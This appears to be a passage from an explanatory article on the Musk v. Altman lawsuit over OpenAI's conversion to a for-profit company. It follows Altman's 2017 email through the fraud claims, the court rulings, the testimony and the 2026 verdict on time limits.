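The caps lasted until October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control of it. Investors and staff now own ordinary shares with no ceiling on their returns. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Selling new shares dilutes those percentages. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and Bret Taylor chairs both its board and the company's, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

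Altman testified that he is still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, because OpenAI's nonprofit is now one of the largest in the world. Whether the nonprofit gained by exchanging its 2023 terms for a 26 percent stake depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 terms gave the nonprofit only 2 percent of profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received $4 billion under those terms, compared with $52 billion from the stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received roughly $739 billion under the 2023 terms, compared with $260 billion from the stake. The $739 billion figure is correct only if the profit caps stayed fixed, but Microsoft's was due to rise every year.

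## How Musk, OpenAI and the court used the email

Musk first sued Altman and OpenAI in state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's objections to it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November he expanded it to 26 claims and attached emails between the founders as exhibits. His fraud claim rested on two messages from September 2017: Altman's line about the nonprofit structure, and Zilis's report to Musk the next day that Altman and Brockman both wanted to keep the nonprofit.

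Musk argued that the two men had reassured him while secretly planning a for-profit, and that he kept supporting OpenAI because he believed them. OpenAI published the same thread on 13 December 2024 in a timeline, under the statement that it had rejected Musk's terms because they would give him "unilateral control". In its commentary, OpenAI quoted Brockman and Sutskever's letter and Musk's replies but did not discuss Altman's line.

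The two uses of the thread are compatible. Musk could have wanted a for-profit that he controlled, and his co-founders could still have misled him after he didn't get it. OpenAI's timeline is strong evidence that Musk did not object to a for-profit on principle, but much weaker evidence that his co-founders were candid with him after the talks collapsed.

### The rulings of 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit until a trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, denied his request on 4 March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the emails from the period when Musk seemed upset about OpenAI's structure "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered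 turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

Her main reason was that it remained "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, which the recipient must use it for. If Musk's donations had not created one, OpenAI could not have breached it. But Fortune (2025) reported that she thought the public interest was serious enough to offer a trial as early as that autumn.

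On 1 May she dismissed Musk's claim that the founders' emails added up to an express contract (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). She let the fraud claim go forward, describing the statements behind it as "actionable non-puffery". Puffery is the legal term for vague praise or enthusiasm that no sensible person would rely on. "I remain enthusiastic" looks a lot like puffery, so the ruling helped Musk. But at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and Musk still had to produce evidence.

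### The fraud claim, element by element

Under California law, Musk had to prove that Altman or Brockman made a false statement, knew it was false and meant him to rely on it. He also had to show that he reasonably relied on it and that doing so harmed him. A promise counts as a false statement if the person making it does not intend to keep it.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial, which a court can grant when no important fact is in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 15 January 2026. Her ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes Altman's email twice. She dated the email to the day after Musk's threat to stop funding, which supports the court exhibit's date of 21 September over the date on OpenAI's blog.

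**A false statement.** OpenAI argued that Altman's line and Brockman's similar message were "at best, expressions of present feeling". It cited a case in which the court found a defendant's statement that he was "committed" to a company too vague to be fraud. Altman's wording was even vaguer. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because the statements concerned "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure", which she considered a potential matter of fact. She judged Altman's line together with what he and Brockman had told Zilis, and did not say whether the line alone would have been enough. It probably wouldn't have been, though it sounds more like an assurance when read as a reply to Musk's demand for a firm commitment.

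The fraud claim required **knowledge that the statement was false**. OpenAI did not argue this point separately, beyond saying there was no evidence that Musk's co-founders had misled him. The judge relied on Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which she said "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Knowledge was the weakest part of the fraud case against Altman personally. She cited nothing comparable by him, and the two assurances of his that she quoted date from September, before the notes. However, she also wrote that he and Brockman had told Musk around 6 November that they remained committed to the nonprofit.

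The order quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reacting to Altman's later plans. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to launch a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Scott wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". But Scott was guessing at the donors' views, and Zilis was briefing Musk on Altman's fundraising plans that same month. Scott also wrote six months after September 2017, so his email doesn't show what Altman was planning then.

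**Justified reliance** depended heavily on when Musk gave his money, and accounts differ. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes the $38 million as "seed money", and Newsday dates it to OpenAI's "first years". According to the January order, Musk's payments ran from 2016 until 14 September 2020. He spent $12.7 million of the total on OpenAI's office rent. Nearly all of the remaining $25.3 million or so must have been the quarterly gifts of $5 million that he halted in August 2017.

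Everything Musk gave after Altman's email of 21 September 2017 was therefore rent. He paid a few months' rent between the email and his departure from the board in February 2018, and just under $10 million after that. In total, he gave roughly $11 million after the email and $27 million before it. Musk's side has put his contributions higher, at $44 million, and OpenAI has said about $45 million, according to the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). The extra money probably came before the email, since Birchall had already counted $31.4 million for 2016 and 2017.

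OpenAI argued that Musk could not have relied on the email because he had stopped his main gifts a month before Altman sent it. He never restarted them. He had made further funding conditional on a firm commitment, so if Altman's reply had satisfied him, the quarterly payments should have resumed. But Musk kept paying the rent for three years and stayed on the board for another five months. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could reasonably see that as reliance.

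Musk's testimony made this harder for him. He said in a pretrial deposition that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" and that Altman and Brockman really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". OpenAI said this proved that he never believed them. But Musk also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as a nonprofit. The judge held that Musk's suspicion did not prove he knew he couldn't trust them. That seems right, because people often ask for reassurance when they are suspicious, and then accept it.

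OpenAI also had no separate argument about harm. By trusting the email, Musk could have directly lost at most about $11 million in rent. His expert valued his contribution to OpenAI at up to $109.43 billion, but that figure covered everything he gave, most of it before Altman wrote the email.

OpenAI also said that Musk had sued too late. He had three years from when he discovered the fraud, or should have discovered it, to bring a fraud claim. Since he sued in August 2024, anything he learned before August 2021 could defeat the claim. OpenAI pointed to his suspicions in 2017 and to the documents Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not grasp the full extent until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

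There was evidence for both accounts. The judge found no sign that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. But in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge left the question to a jury.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated the ruling when he said it confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk "knowingly false assurances". On summary judgment, a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. Gonzalez Rogers found that a jury could believe Musk, without deciding whether he was right.

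### Why the fraud claims left the case

The jury never considered Musk's two fraud claims, the second of which was constructive fraud, based on breach of a duty of trust. Musk agreed to drop both shortly before the trial and said he would not seek an award for himself or his companies, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them on Friday 24 April 2026, and jury selection began the following Monday. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that this left two claims for trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense.

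Musk said he wanted to "streamline" the case and focus on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. He also had less to gain from proving fraud by then. He had stopped asking for compensation for himself, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World explained that the judge had ruled he therefore could not get punitive damages. He was instead asking for as much as $134 billion to go to OpenAI's charity. The fraud claims were probably also the hardest to prove, because he had to show what his co-founders intended and that he had trusted them at a time when, by his own account, he felt tricked.

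Dropping them made Altman's email much less important. The charitable trust claim depended on the terms on which Musk had given his money, which he said were that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Altman wrote the email after Musk had given about 70 percent of the $38 million, so it could not have set the terms for most of the money. At best, it was evidence of how Altman understood terms that already existed.

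### What the testimony added

Altman testified in May 2026 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, which shows how he reconciles his old email with the present company. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion that January, but the stake is in a for-profit company, so his testimony is poor evidence of what he meant by the nonprofit structure in 2017.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to attack Altman's honesty, because so much of his defence depended on his own account of his motives. Molo asked about the chief executive title in cross-examination to probe those motives. Altman left the Y Combinator interest out of his 2022 text to Musk, which is a reason to be careful with his account but doesn't show that he was lying about the nonprofit five years earlier.

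Altman also told the court, AFP reported, that Musk had wanted 90 percent of OpenAI. The surviving messages from the time put the figure at 50 to 60 percent. Musk may have opened with a higher demand, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. But the lower range comes from people who were negotiating the deal, while Altman was testifying as a defendant nearly nine years later.

Sworn testimony is most useful here when it hurts the person giving it. Musk's admission that in 2017 he suspected a swindle damaged his case on reliance and timing, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. Altman's statement that he remains enthusiastic didn't hurt him, so it is weaker evidence. Testimony can also explain what the emails leave out, such as the political ambitions that Brockman and Sutskever asked about. It can't establish how Altman felt on a particular morning in September 2017, especially after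 both sides had spent years arguing over the same sentence.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not decide the allegations themselves.

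The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust or whether Musk believed Altman's email. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so that claim was late if Musk knew or should have known enough before August 2022. The jurors could have thought that he trusted Altman completely in 2017 and still have found that he should have sued sooner.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He would first have to win on timing. Even that would not by itself revive the fraud claims, because he dropped them before the trial.
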